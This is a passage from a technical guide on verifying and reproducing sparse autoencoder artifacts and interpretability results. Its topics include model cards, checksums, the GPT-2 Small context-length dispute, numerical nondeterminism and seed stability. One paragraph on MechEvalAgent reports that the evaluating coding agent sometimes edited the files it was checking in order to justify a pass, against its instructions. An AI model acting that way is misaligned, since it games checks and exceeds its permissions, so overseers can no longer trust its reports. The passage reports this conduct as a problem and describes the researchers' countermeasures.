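The supplement also includes a program that recomputes the paper's statistics from saved measurements. In the Llama experiment, the original edit changed the model's preferred answer on 175 of 304 inputs. An alternative edit, scaled to the same overall size, failed to change it on 11 of those 175. The program can confirm these counts, along with the averages and confidence intervals, but it doesn't run the models. If the researchers had loaded the wrong SAE, the saved measurements would be wrong and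 the program wouldn't detect the mistake.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish whether the statistics follow from the measurements, whether the saved edits are the ones the paper describes, and whether another run gives the same model outputs. They repeated the Llama experiment on a second machine, and all the saved arrays matched exactly. An outsider can't yet repeat it from the supplement alone, because doing so requires scripts and arrays that the researchers kept internally.

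In *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, Deshpande (2026) trained SAEs for GPT-2 Small with an extra term in the training objective and linked each set of results to a commit of the code. The main experiment used commit 79607d4, a set of control runs used 38b4c3b, and a later test that inserted the reconstructions into the model used 4fe3e91. Code changes during a project, so a reader who ran the final version for everything might get different numbers for the early experiments. A manifest records hashes of the code, settings, inputs, SAE checkpoints and results, and the paper prints the beginning of the manifest's checksum so readers can tell whether anyone has edited it since.

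Access to the SAEs is the weaker point, since Deshpande keeps them outside the paper's repository. A reader who retrains one from the released code can't verify it with the published checksum, because small numerical differences between machines would change the bytes even if the new SAE were just as good. The paper also identifies the subject model only as openai-community/gpt2, with no commit hash. This is unlikely to cause trouble with a model as old as GPT-2, but omitting the hash would be riskier for a recent chat model whose owner is still correcting its template.

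Luo and Peng (2026) did not keep enough information to identify exactly all the models in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, their paper on evaluating AI agents. They recorded the package versions and later recomputed the checksums of all 12 results files used in their main report, and every one matched. But their archived settings name the three subject models without a fixed revision for each. They acknowledge this and advise against claiming that the model files are identical to the originals based on their names.

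Luo and Peng's settings allowed the loading software to run Python code from a model's repository, so for any model that needs such code, the missing hashes leave the version of the code unknown as well as that of the weights. However, they ran the models from local copies. Anyone who still has those copies could compute the checksums and search the repositories' histories for matching commits, which would probably identify the versions used.

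A record can also be complete but private. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) fixes the revisions of all its models and datasets, but its source code is unreleased. The paper prints the first 16 characters of the protocol's SHA-256 hash. Readers can't reproduce anything with those characters, but if the protocol is published later, they can check whether it is the version the paper refers to.

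### Checking a card field by field

Once the version is fixed, the user can compare the model card with the files at that commit, the paper and the loader's list of releases. The earlier figures for Hugging Face models in general suggest that many cards will have gaps or be out of date, although cards for SAEs could be better or worse.

| Field on the card | Where to check it | What the check can miss |
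|---|---|---|
| Subject model | Width of the arrays, configuration file, paper | Base and chat versions have the same width |
| Layer and site | Folder names, configuration file, loader's list | Whether the count starts at 0 or 1 |
| Number of latents | Shape of the encoder matrix | Very little |
| Activation function | Configuration file, and whether the weights include thresholds | Other steps, such as scaling by decoder norms |
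| L0 | Configuration file, paper | Whether the number is a target or a measurement |
| Loading instructions | Loader's list in the installed version | Conversions inside the loader |
| Training text | Paper | Errors in the paper, since the weights don't reveal the text |

If the card, configuration files and arrays disagree, the arrays are the best evidence, because the loader computes with them regardless of the card. Configuration files are usually the next best, since training software tends to write them automatically, though a converted or hand-edited file can be wrong. People mostly write cards by hand, often adapting one from a similar repository.

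Other sites that describe the same SAE can also have mistakes. Suppose an entry on Neuronpedia gave ReLU as the activation function of a JumpReLU SAE. For a latent with a threshold of 2 and an encoder output of 1.5, the correct activation value is 0, but a user who followed the entry would get 1.5. Many latents would then be active when they shouldn't be, and L0 would be too high. A set of thresholds in the weights file would show that the SAE uses JumpReLU. If an entry names a dataset, the user should compare it with the paper's account of training, because it may be the dataset the site used to find example texts for each latent, not the one used to train the SAE.

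### The Gemma Scope 2 card for Gemma 3 4B

A card from a major publisher contained such an error. McDougall and colleagues' repository gemma-scope-2-4b-it contains SAEs for the chat version of Gemma 3 4B. In August 2026, its card correctly identified that model, but a few lines later it described the example folder, `resid_post`, as SAEs trained on the residual stream of gemma-v3-270m-pt, the base version of a much smaller model.

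The card placed the SAEs in this folder at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth, but its sample code asked for layer 12. Gemma 3 4B has 34 layers and the 270M model has 18, which gives the following positions:

| Depth | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 270M |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 17 | 9 |
| 65% | 22.1 | 11.7 |
| 85% | 28.9 | 15.3 |

Layer 12 is about 35% of the way through the 4B model, which doesn't match any of the four depths, but in the 270M model it matches the 65% position almost exactly. Both errors probably arose because McDougall and colleagues wrote the text for the 270M base model and reused it for the 4B chat model, changing the repository name but not the example. If so, the errors don't affect the SAEs themselves.

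The weights can confirm which model size the SAEs are for. Activations have 2,560 coordinates in Gemma 3 4B and 640 in the 270M model, and each decoder direction must have the same number of coordinates as the activations. A user who loaded the 270M model because of the card's sentence about it would therefore get an error. The mistake would have been much harder to notice if the card had named the base version of the 4B model, whose activations also have 2,560 coordinates.

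The sample code should also fail if it looks for layer 12 in `resid_post`. A user might then turn to `resid_post_all`, which the card describes as covering every layer with fewer widths and sparsity levels. That folder should contain layer 12, and an SAE from it may be perfectly usable, but layer 12 isn't one of the four depths McDougall and colleagues chose for the main set. The sample also specifies about 16,000 latents and a "small" L0, while the card recommends 64,000 or 256,000 latents and a "medium" L0. A beginner who corrects only the layer would therefore still get an SAE that the card doesn't recommend for general use.

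The user should check the sample's release name, gemma-scope-2-4b-it-resid_post, against SAELens's list. Names for the first Gemma Scope suite shorten the site to "res", as in gemma-scope-2b-pt-res-canonical, so the list may use a different name. A second code example at the top of the page has placeholders for the release and the SAE instead, and links to the list. The list that comes with the installed version of SAELens is the one to use, because the linked one may include releases that an older version can't load.

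The card's description of the folders also conflicts with its overview of the suite. The description lists one folder for crosscoders, which read several layers at once, and another for cross-layer transcoders, which predict MLP outputs throughout the model. According to the overview, the suite has crosscoders only for base models and cross-layer transcoders only for the 270M and 1B models. The repository is for a 4B chat model, so neither folder should exist. The file listing at the recorded commit would show whether they exist.

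The card is less precise about sparsity than the files. It gives target L0 ranges of 10 to 20 for "small", 30 to 60 for "medium" and 60 to 150 for "large", and refers users to each SAE's config.json for the exact value. Two SAEs labelled "large" could therefore have target L0 values that differ by a factor of 2.5. A user should copy the exact value into the manifest and treat it as a target until a test on real text confirms it.

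The card identifies the subject model (with the error above), the sites, the available files and a loader, but it doesn't specify a chat template, an evaluation text or a numerical precision. Nor does it report variance explained or spliced loss for any SAE. Some of this information is in the suite's paper, which the card links to, so a user who wants to test an SAE has to combine the card, the paper and the configuration file. When they conflict, the manifest should record which value the user chose and why. The card lists McDougall as the contact, and sending him the commit hash and the incorrect lines could save other users the same work.

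## Testing an artifact against its published numbers

A matching checksum shows that the user has the right file, but they can run it incorrectly. The checksum will still match if they read from a neighbouring layer, skip a rescaling step or test on overly long texts, and these mistakes usually cause no error message.

These mistakes change how the SAE behaves, so measuring its behaviour can reveal them. If the SAE reproduces the published L0, variance explained and spliced loss on the publisher's kind of text, the setup is probably right, because most mistakes would have changed at least one of these numbers. A mismatch is harder to interpret because it doesn't show which part is wrong. Testing the simplest parts first helps narrow down the cause.

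### The order of the tests

| Test | Expected result | Likely fault if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare the array shapes with the card and the subject model | Same width and number of latents | Wrong file or model size |
| 2. Run the subject model alone | The publisher's unmodified loss | Wrong model version, tokenizer or text |
| 3. Put the original activations back unchanged | The loss from test 2 | The code reads and writes at different places |
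| 4. Put zeros in their place | A much higher loss | The code doesn't change the model at all |
| 5. Measure L0 | The published value | Scaling, biases, thresholds or special tokens |
| 6. Measure variance explained | The published value | Hook point, decoder or a different formula |
| 7. Measure spliced loss | The published value | Context length, text or special tokens |

The user can't tell the layer from the shapes, but can check the hook point by running the SAE on activations from the stated site and its neighbours to see where it explains the most variance. As with direction vectors, a peak one site away suggests a difference in numbering.

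With TransformerLens, the tests that change the model's activations take only a few lines:

```python
site = "blocks.7.hook_resid_pre"
normal, cache = model.run_with_cache(tokens, return_type="loss")
saved = cache[site]

def loss_with(replacement):
    return model.run_with_hooks(
        tokens, return_type="loss",
        fwd_hooks=[(site, lambda x, hook: replacement)])

unchanged = loss_with(saved)                  # should equal normal
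zeros = loss_with(torch.zeros_like(saved))    # should be much higher
spliced = loss_with(sae.decode(sae.encode(saved)))
```

Putting the saved activations back should return the model's normal loss. If the loss rises, the script is probably reading activations from one place and writing them to another. This can easily happen when a user takes activations from the hidden-states list in Transformers and writes them back with a separate hook. The loss also stays normal if the script never writes anything, so the user should also try replacing the activations with zeros.

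Each remaining test depends on more of the system. L0 depends only on the encoder, variance explained adds the decoder, and spliced loss adds the later layers of the subject model. The first metric to differ from its published value is therefore a clue to the fault, though not a reliable one. In the toy example, reading from the wrong layer left L0 unchanged.

The user has to decide whether to include the start token in the averages and whether to replace its activation with the SAE's output. Later tokens can attend to the start token, so a bad reconstruction of its activation can raise the loss across the whole sequence even if the averages exclude that token. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that SAEs moved between a base model and its chat version failed on activations with unusually large norms, such as those of start tokens.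 These were less than 1% of the activations, but they caused cascading errors. If the spliced loss is far too high, the user can try leaving the start token's original activation in place.

### The dispute over the GPT-2 Small SAEs

On 2 February 2024, Joseph Bloom released 12 SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, one per layer, in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. Each had about 25,000 latents and was trained on 300 million tokens of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages.

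Within a day, a reader reported a bug in the training code. Bloom had used ghost gradients, an extra training term meant to revive latents that never activate. The term should have used the exponential of a dead latent's encoder output, but the code applied ReLU first. A dead latent's encoder output is negative, so ReLU set it to 0, the exponential was always 1, and the term gave the encoder no gradient. Bloom ran further experiments and concluded that the SAEs were still quite good. They had few dead latents mainly because he had also reduced the total number of latents.

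Tests against published numbers wouldn't have found this bug, because Bloom had measured the SAEs that the faulty code produced. The numbers soon came into question when a second researcher reported in the comments trying to reproduce them for layers 1 and 7 with separate evaluation code. The table shows the results on OpenWebText. GPT-2 Small's unmodified loss was about 3.3.

| | Layer 1, published | Layer 1, remeasured | Layer 7, published | Layer 7, remeasured |
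|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 14.68 | 15 | 57.29 | 59.2 |
| Variance explained | 98.37% | 95% | 93.08% | 86% |
| Latents that ever activate | 83.4% | 46% | 100% | 96% |
| Spliced loss | 3.33 | 6.45 | 3.45 | 4.38 |

The measured L0 was close to the published value. The share of live latents was lower than published, but the second researcher thought this could be explained by the test's small sample of 8,192 tokens. A latent that activates on one token in 10,000 has only about a 56% chance of appearing in that sample. The spliced losses differed by more than sampling error could explain, and the second researcher thought a bug was equally likely to be in the test or in the published evaluation.

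The first possible explanation for Bloom's low loss was padding, the filler tokens that bring short texts up to a fixed length. Padding is easy to predict, so including it would have made the loss look too low, but Bloom's reply suggests that he used hardly any. He also doubted his number because it came from a small batch at the end of training, but the loss stayed low when he averaged over more batches.

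Bloom then asked whether the second researcher had used the wrong hook point. His SAEs read the residual stream before each block, so "layer 0" means the embeddings and "layer 1" means the output of the first block. But the second researcher had already checked that two libraries gave the same activations, and the matching L0 also made a wrong hook point unlikely. A different dataset could also have explained the large gap in loss, because the second researcher had first used other text, but the gap remained after switching to OpenWebText.

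The two also computed variance explained differently, because Bloom's code hadn't subtracted the mean activation. Correcting this barely changed his values, so centring can't explain much of the gap between 98% and 95% or between 93% and 86%.

Bloom loaded one of the second researcher's SAEs into his own code and got very poor results, which became reasonable when he added the decoder bias to the activations. He inferred that the second researcher's code didn't subtract the bias before encoding. The code did subtract it, and the error was more likely in Bloom's conversion of the file. When he tried the same correction on all of the second researcher's residual-stream SAEs, it helped only some of them, so he dropped the decoder bias as an explanation.

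Logan Riggs, a third researcher, found the cause. He loaded Bloom's SAEs and got results similar to Bloom's on the first 128 tokens of a text but much worse results after that. Bloom had trained and evaluated on contexts of 128 tokens, while the second researcher had used contexts of any length. The second researcher's code reproduced Bloom's results when contexts were limited to 128 tokens. The long contexts probably also account for most of the gap in variance explained.

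GPT-2's position embeddings probably cause the decline. The model adds a separate learned vector for each position in the context, so activations after the 128th token contain position vectors that the SAEs never saw in training. The second researcher's own SAE for a small Pythia model, also trained on contexts of at most 128 tokens, showed no such decline. Pythia uses rotary embeddings, which don't add a position vector to the residual stream. But the two sets of SAEs also differed in their training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

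Both sets of loss measurements were correct for the text they were taken on. Checking L0 alone would not have revealed the problem, but plotting the loss by token position would have done so almost immediately. The release post's settings included the dataset, learning rate and number of training tokens, but not the context length. Neuronpedia's entry for the layer 9 SAE now lists a context size of 128, along with the dataset, exact hook point and precision.

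The second researcher suggested publishing the increase in loss both for the training length and for arbitrary lengths. A user should likewise test the SAE at the publisher's length, to check the setup, and at the length of the planned experiment, because an SAE can pass the first test and still be unsuitable for the experiment.

Passing doesn't show that the SAE is good, either. Another commenter noted that a loss increase of 0.3, slightly more than in Bloom's worst layer, is roughly the gap in loss between Pythia's 410M and 2.8B models on the Pile. Others replied that this comparison is inexact because the text and tokenizers differ.

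### The Gemma Scope L0 question

In *The L0 of the SAE does not quite match*, ShayanShamsi described running a layer 20 Gemma Scope SAE for the base version of Gemma 2 9B on activations from the chat version. The SAE's filename gave an average L0 of 68. On an 83-token text, the first token activated 5,245 latents, almost a third of the total, and the other tokens each activated between 56 and 155.

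Google replied that this was expected because the chat model's activations generally have larger norms, which activate more latents in an SAE trained on the base model. This explanation fits the general pattern but doesn't account for everything in the list.

The first token was almost certainly the start token, which Lieberum and colleagues left out of both the training data and the metrics, so the published L0 does not cover it. Including it raises the mean count from 105 to 167.

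The user's code also counted activation values above 1 instead of above 0. This makes no difference if every latent's threshold is at least 1, but otherwise it misses some active latents. The comparable L0 was therefore 105 or higher, so the gap from 68 was at least as large as it appeared.

A fair test would run the same SAE on the base model, leave out the start token and count every positive value, preferably on many texts. If L0 came out near 68, the file and loader would be fine and the rest of the gap would come from the chat model. ShayanShamsi didn't report such a run, so Google's explanation is plausible but untested in this case.

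Lieberum and colleagues tried rescaling the chat model's activations to the base model's average norm. This lowered L0, which supports Google's explanation, but slightly worsened the trade-off between L0 and reconstruction error. Their separate SAEs for the chat model cover layer 20, so the user didn't have to rely on one made for the base model.

Lieberum and colleagues found that splicing an SAE from the base model into a chat model sometimes lowered the loss on user prompts. They suggest this happens because chat training teaches a model to write responses, not to predict what users type. A negative delta loss on prompts is therefore not necessarily a bug, and the model's own responses are better test text.

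### Setting a tolerance for sampling error

Even a correct setup rarely reproduces the published numbers exactly, because the user tests on a different sample of text. The user therefore needs to decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable.

The unit for this calculation should be the context, not the token, because errors within one document tend to be similar. For each context, the user subtracts the model's normal loss from its spliced loss, then computes the standard deviation $s$ of these differences. If the user has $m$ contexts and the publisher had $M$ of the same kind, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

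$$SE = s\sqrt{\frac{1}{m} + \frac{1}{M}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a publisher reports a delta loss of 0.150 from 2,000 contexts of 128 tokens. The user measures 0.162 on 100 contexts and finds $s = 0.05$. The standard error is

$$SE = 0.05\sqrt{\frac{1}{100} + \frac{1}{2000}} \approx 0.0051$$

The difference of 0.012 is acceptable because it is within the tolerance of three standard errors, about 0.015. If the user had treated all 12,800 tokens as independent, with a standard deviation of 0.4 per token, the tolerance would have been about 0.011, and the user would have started looking for a fault that may not exist.

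More text makes the test stricter. With 400 contexts, the correct tolerance falls to about 0.008, so a difference still at 0.012 would be worth investigating.

A tolerance of three standard errors is useful because users often make many comparisons. Checking three metrics on 12 SAEs gives 36 comparisons. Assuming roughly normal errors, one or two comparisons would fail by chance at a tolerance of two standard errors, even if everything were right. With three standard errors, the expected number of chance failures is about 0.1.

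The same formula works for L0. Variance explained is a ratio of two averages, so its uncertainty is easier to estimate by resampling whole contexts with replacement many times and measuring how much the result varies. Comparing raw spliced losses is less sensitive than comparing delta losses, because some texts are much harder to predict than others and this variation largely cancels in the subtraction.

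Rounding also limits how precisely an artifact can be tested. Bloom's table gives an unmodified loss of 3.3 and a spliced loss of 3.33 at layer 1. The unmodified loss could be anything from 3.25 to 3.35 before rounding, so the delta loss could be anything from about −0.03 to 0.09. For those SAEs, the spliced loss is the better number to compare against.

Testing on more contexts does not correct for a difference in the kind of text. If the publisher used web pages and the user tests on legal documents, more contexts will give a more precise figure for legal documents, but the published figure is for web pages.

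### Numerical differences between machines

Results can also differ when the tokens are the same. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because 1004 rounds back to 1000 each time, while 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. *OPEN-1B* (2026) explains that GPUs split long sums into parts and combine them in hardware-specific patterns. A program can therefore give identical results every time on one machine and different results on another.

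Batch size can have the same effect on a single machine, because it changes how the GPU divides the work. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes software that prevents this but slows matrix multiplication by about 20%. Results with that software still depend on the type of GPU.

Two runs with the same stated precision can have different numerical errors. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) measured errors in matrix products on several processors. On two NVIDIA cards, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic had errors of about $10^{-6}$, while TF32, a faster mode that rounds the inputs more coarsely, had errors of $3 \times 10^{-4}$, over 200 times as large. Both modes work on 32-bit arrays, so a manifest that records only "float32" doesn't show which one a script used.

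The two common 16-bit formats, bfloat16 and fp16, fail in different ways. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured how much the probability of the model's top token varied between runtime configurations. The average standard deviation was 0.002 to 0.005 in bfloat16 and less than 0.001 in fp16. However, fp16 cannot represent values above 65,504. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), a Gemma model run in fp16 produced activations above this limit, and every stored activation from the middle of the model onwards was "not a number". The output of block 3 was still finite, so a quick test at an early layer would have missed the failure.

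These effects are usually small in averages and larger in results that depend on a cutoff or a single choice. For example, Lieberum and colleagues found that bfloat16 barely changes an SAE's average scores. *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports slight drift in activations between GPU models and library versions, but a baseline result came out the same in all four subject areas.

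Generated text is much less stable, because one different token can change the text that follows. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) reran tests of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on a second GPU of the same architecture, with the same software and requests. The outputs differed in about 58% of calls in the main experiments, but no configuration's accuracy changed by more than 0.010. A user should test an SAE on fixed text rather than newly generated responses, because activations from different responses aren't comparable token by token.

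Interpretability results often depend on cutoffs. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used SAEs to build attribution graphs, which show how latents influence one another, and kept 10,000 connections in each. One archived graph later failed to rebuild on a different type of GPU, although the code, libraries, data, SAE and model weights were unchanged. Four archived graphs rebuilt exactly on their original types of GPU, but not on a newer one. For the graph that first failed, the difference was about as large as the usual difference between two training runs with different random seeds. According to the paper, rounding had reordered connections near the cutoff. A user could easily have mistaken the mismatch for a real difference between models.

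Numerical noise varies with the experiment, so the user should measure it. Running the same tokens with two batch sizes, and on a second GPU if one is available, gives a rough estimate. Each comparison should change only one thing. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* couldn't separate the effects of precision and GPU in some of its comparisons because both had changed.

The tolerance also depends on what the user compares the result with. If it is the publisher's average from other text, sampling error will usually be much larger than numerical noise. There is no sampling error when the user compares against saved values for the same tokens, so even a small shift in the average deserves attention.

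### An audit that reproduced published figures first

In *Published Unlearning Numbers Move Per Checkpoint*, a large study of unlearning, Shen and Li (2026) tested many image classifiers from two public releases against their published numbers. Unlearning methods try to remove the influence of some training data from a finished model. Before drawing any conclusions about a checkpoint, Shen and Li checked that it reproduced its published accuracy on the removed, kept and test data, each to within 0.02.

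Of the 327 checkpoints in the main groups, 263 (80%) passed. A separate check covered 73 checkpoints that had failed the unlearning benchmark's own criterion, and 42 of these passed. Another 35 came without usable results to test them against.

SalUn accounted for 63 of the 64 failures in the main groups, while the other methods passed in 261 of 262 cases. In the larger release, 54 of the 55 failing SalUn checkpoints in the main groups missed only the published accuracy on removed data. Their other two figures matched almost exactly, so the weights had loaded correctly. Shen and Li concluded that SalUn's publishers had scored a different set of removed items, which the release didn't document. As with GPT-2 Small, the matching metrics helped to locate the cause of the mismatch.

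The 80% figure can't be applied to SAEs. It comes from image classifiers, and Shen and Li chose the two releases because both came with published results for each checkpoint, which many releases don't.

Shen and Li's tolerance of 0.02 also seems too loose to catch some mistakes. The original classifier from one release had a published accuracy of 0.8328, which they reproduced to all four decimals. When they prepared the images in two slightly different ways, they got 0.8217 and 0.8131, both wrong but within 0.02 of the published figure. Most correct setups matched far more closely than 0.02, so a user who sees agreement to three or four decimals on most files has reason to suspect one that is off by 0.01.

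After a checkpoint passed the check against its published figures, Shen and Li recalculated the averages and variances in its normalisation layers without changing the trained weights. Of the 221 checkpoints they tested repeatedly, 47 gained more than 1.2 percentage points of accuracy on the removed data. Correcting an error in an earlier version of their procedure reduced the largest average shift for any method from 5.02 to 2.47 points. Reproducing the published figures had confirmed the checkpoints and the scoring code, but it couldn't detect a mistake in the later experiment.

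## Running a paper's code and repeating its finding

An SAE that matches its published scores is only part of the evidence for a paper's claim, which also depends on the code that ran the experiment. A user who plans to build on the paper can reproduce the result by rerunning the code, then try to replicate the finding with new materials, since a useful finding should survive a change of SAE or subject model.

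### How much interpretability code runs as described

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) tested the code of interpretability projects with MechEvalAgent, an automated evaluator that runs on Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. MechEvalAgent reads a project's plan, code and report, runs the code, and marks each item on a checklist as a pass or a failure. The checklist has three parts:

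- Coherence: whether the code follows the plan and the results support the conclusions.
- Reproducibility: whether the code runs, and whether an independent run gives the same results to within 5%.
- Generalizability: whether the finding holds for at least one example in a new model and on new data.

During the independent run, the agent can't see the original report, so it can't copy the published numbers. A second agent then compares the two sets of results.

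The test covered 30 projects in three groups of ten. In the first group, an AI research agent tried to repeat known results. In the second, it studied open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The third group consisted of repositories that human researchers had published with their papers.

Over 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure. The first figure includes failures that don't make a result irreproducible, because some of the reproducibility checks are on coding style. For example, a block of code fails if it repeats another block's computation, which makes the code longer but not wrong. A block that stops with an error also fails, even if the research agent corrected the mistake in the next block. Bai and colleagues also ran the evaluator three times and counted an item as failed if it failed in any run, which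 can raise the figure. But many of the failures were real obstacles, such as missing packages, models that didn't load and arrays of the wrong shape.

The results for the three groups were similar in most respects:

| | Known results, repeated by an agent | Open questions, studied by an agent | Human-written repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate on the checklist | 75.0% | 75.7% | 78.9% |
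| Projects without adequate error bars or significance tests | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Agreement between MechEvalAgent and a human evaluator | 86.4% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| Average time for a human evaluator | 1.0 hour | 2.3 hours | 3.35 hours |
| Typical time for MechEvalAgent | Under 30 minutes | Under 30 minutes | About 1 hour |

At most two of the 30 projects passed every reproducibility check, so at least eight of the ten human-written repositories failed at least one. All the generalizability failures were in human-written repositories. Bai and colleagues attribute this partly to demonstration code that works only with particular model architectures. But they hadn't tied the research agent's tasks to an architecture, so the groups differ too much to show whether people or agents write more reliable research code.

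Human evaluators applied the same checklist and found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 others. Of the combined 138 problems, the people found 63% and the agent 86%, though the agent had the advantage of three chances to flag each item. The paper's appendix also gives an average of 4.57 problems per project that only the agent found, which would make 137 rather than 51. The appendix has probably mislabelled this figure, since 137 is almost exactly the combined total.

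Running the code made a large difference. Bai and colleagues also tried one evaluator that saw only the report and another that could read the code but not run it. These two evaluators' agreement with the human evaluators averaged about 45%, compared with over 80% for the full system, and they tended to mark too many items as failed. A user who reads a repository without running it may misjudge it in the same way.

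### Missing scripts, a broken notebook and a changed correlation

One of the human-written repositories belongs to a paper on erasing a concept from a language model. The paper reports a probing analysis of the model's activations and tests of how well the erasure withstands attacks, but in January 2026 the repository had no code for either. A user could run the erasure method but couldn't repeat some of the main tests of whether it works. The human evaluator also noticed the gap, but wrote only that parts of the results had no implementation. A user can find such gaps without running any code by listing the paper's results and looking for the script that produces each one.

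Another repository, for a paper on how language models track what characters in a story believe, contained a notebook that wouldn't open. Jupyter notebooks are JSON text files, and this one was missing its last closing braces. Both MechEvalAgent and the human evaluator found the fault. A checksum wouldn't have caught it, because the published file itself was broken. A user who runs into this can look for an intact version in the commit history or try adding the missing braces.

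The third case comes from the agent-written projects. The research agent studied how a model completes acronyms, such as CEO for "Chief Executive Officer". It proposed a circuit, a small set of model components that should account for the behaviour, and reported a correlation of 0.66 as a measure of the circuit's quality. MechEvalAgent followed the written instructions and got 0.72. The report didn't mention that the original code used only the first 20 examples, and MechEvalAgent used all of them. MechEvalAgent found the discrepancy in all three evaluation runs, but the human evaluator missed it.

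The new value is better for the proposed circuit, but it is about 9% higher than the old one, so the result failed the 5% check. If each example contributes one point to the correlation, the standard error of the original value is roughly

$$\frac{1 - r^2}{\sqrt{n-1}} = \frac{1 - 0.66^2}{\sqrt{19}} \approx 0.13$$

A difference of 0.06 is well within that margin, so the two numbers are compatible. The fault is in the report, which presented a rough estimate from 20 examples as if it came from the whole dataset.

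Some errors are visible without running anything. In another agent-written project, the report said that the results "strongly" supported the proposed circuit, although the circuit's measured performance was −4.2% of the full model's. The human evaluators also caught 20 problems that MechEvalAgent missed. In one project, the report presented a neuron's score of +0.13 as a general result, when it came from a single translation task. MechEvalAgent found the line of code that switched subject models after a loading error, which explained a change that a person had criticised as unjustified.

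These comparisons rest on only three human evaluators, all of whom co-wrote the paper. Only one of them assessed each project, so there is no measure of how often two evaluators would disagree. The same evaluators rated the quality of MechEvalAgent's judgements, at over 4.7 out of 5 on average. On the check for repeated code, they agreed with the agent for only 30% to 40% of projects.

More worryingly, the evaluating agent in early runs sometimes edited the files it was checking to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to files and used version control to detect changes. They also gave it stricter prompts, which they say nearly solved the problem, but the agent still sometimes altered code it was supposed to copy exactly. A user who gives this work to a coding agent should let it work on a copy and afterwards compare the files with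 the original commit.

### What the NeurIPS checklist asks for

Conference rules encourage researchers to release working code but mostly don't require it. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, rejects papers without review if they omit its checklist. In recent versions of the checklist, researchers state whether their paper provides its code and data, with enough instructions to reproduce the main results. Under the guidelines, those instructions should include the exact command and software environment. But researchers may answer "no", and reviewers can't reject a paper just for lacking code unless the code is central to the contribution, as it is for a new benchmark.

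On the checklist, researchers also report whether they provide documentation with any new assets, such as datasets, code and models. The documentation should cover training, licence and limitations, much as a model card does. For existing assets, researchers should state which version they used. A commit hash would identify the version, but the checklist doesn't specifically require one.

Researchers fill in the checklist themselves, and nobody has to run the code to verify the answers. Users can therefore infer from a "yes" that the code should be available, but not that it works. NeurIPS has a stricter deadline for code in its evaluations and datasets track. For 2026, it required any code and data in a submission to this track to be in final form by the paper deadline of 6 May. This prevents researchers from finishing the code during review, although they can still change the public repository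 later.

### SAEs that differ only in their random seed

A finding about one latent may not replicate even if the code is complete and the SAE loads correctly. A typical claim is that a model has a latent for some concept, but that latent comes from one SAE training run. The random seed, a number that determines the SAE's initial weights, can affect which latents it learns.

Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured the effect of the seed in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two SAEs, identical except for the seed, on the MLP output of the sixth layer of Pythia 160M. Each had 32,768 latents and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

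SAE latents have no natural order, so latent 5 in one SAE may correspond to latent 20,000 in another. To compare two SAEs, Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each latent in one SAE with a different latent in the other so that the average cosine similarity is as high as possible. They ran it separately on the encoder and decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if both runs paired it with the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

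Only 42% of the latents were shared. For a pair of SAEs with about 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. The share of latents without a counterpart fell only slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight.

Some of the latents without a counterpart had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description scored 0.865 out of 1 on an automatic test. The latent it was paired with in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to it and responded to short fragments of words. A clear description is therefore weak evidence that another SAE would contain the same latent, and failing to find a latent in one SAE doesn't show that the model lacks the concept.

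Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the first Gemma Scope suite started from the same seed. If two of those SAEs have similar latents, the shared starting weights may be part of the reason, so finding the same latent in several of them may not be independent confirmation.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the comparison with 96 SAEs for layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For each latent $i$ in one SAE, they calculated how often it reappeared in the others:

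$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of other SAEs with a direction at similarity 0.7 or more}}{95}$$

Gerasimov and colleagues called a latent stable if $\hat{p}_i$ was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05. The average $\hat{p}_i$ was about 0.75, much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42%. The two experiments used different models and sites, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions. Their SAEs also had half as many latents, and Paulo and Belrose had found that smaller SAEs share more of their latents, so no single percentage applies to all SAEs.

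The type of SAE also matters. These are the results at similar sparsity:

| SAE type | L0 | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The ReLU SAE is the most repeatable but reconstructs the activations worst. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap between ReLU SAEs. Training for longer doesn't remove the instability in TopK SAEs, since about 8% of their latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

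The unstable latents contributed little to the SAE's overall performance. Gerasimov and colleagues tested the effect of removing each type, and removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones because unstable latents are active less often. Removing the stable latents still worsened both variance explained and next-token loss much more. Descriptions of unstable latents were also more likely to refer to fragments of words (39% contained "substring", against 11% for stable latents).

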